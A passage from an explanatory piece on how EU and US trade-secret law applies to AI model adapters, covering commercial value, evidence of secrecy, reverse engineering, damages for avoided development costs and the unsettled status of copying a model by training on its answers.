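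A fraud detector also seems to qualify, even if no competitor wants it. The Directive's introduction gives likely harm to the holder's business interests as a sign of commercial value, and the US definition covers information from which another person, such as a fraudster, could profit.

The owner has to provide evidence for all this. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports that the US Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim over customer lists, prices and internal data because the plaintiff had not adequately shown that they were trade secrets. A company with a valuable adapter should therefore keep records of how it performed against the base model, what it cost to develop and who had access to it.

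Shipping an adapter inside a product weakens the owner's position. Under the Directive, someone who lawfully has a product may take it apart and study it, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. US law also doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret. An owner who puts an adapter on customers' devices therefore needs both encryption and a contract that forbids extraction. The Directive doesn't give the same permission to someone who breaks into the owner's servers. It prohibits unauthorized copying of files from which a trade secret "can be deduced", so copying an adapter could be unlawful because of the secrets in its training data.

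US damages roughly follow the distinction between the owner's loss and the thief's saving. A court can award the owner's actual loss plus any unjust enrichment of the thief that the loss doesn't already cover, or a reasonable royalty instead. Judges disagree about when a thief's avoided development costs count as unjust enrichment. IPWatchdog's *Unjust Enrichment Under the DTSA* (2026) describes a case in which Tata Consultancy Services had to pay Computer Sciences Corporation $56 million for avoided development costs, without proof that the owner had lost that much. The court added $112 million in punitive damages, twice the first sum and the legal maximum.

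The Second Circuit, another appeals court, rejected an award based on avoided costs in an earlier case. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the Tata judgment in June 2026, so the disagreement remains. An owner whose adapter would be expensive to recreate may therefore recover much more in one part of the United States than in another.

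The law is less settled on copying a model by training on its answers. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* says that US courts have not explicitly decided whether this violates trade-secret law. Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer quoted in the article, notes that much of this copying happens outside the United States, where American courts have little reach. For now, an owner has to rely mostly on practical measures, such as hiding the model's reasoning and limiting how many answers one customer can collect.
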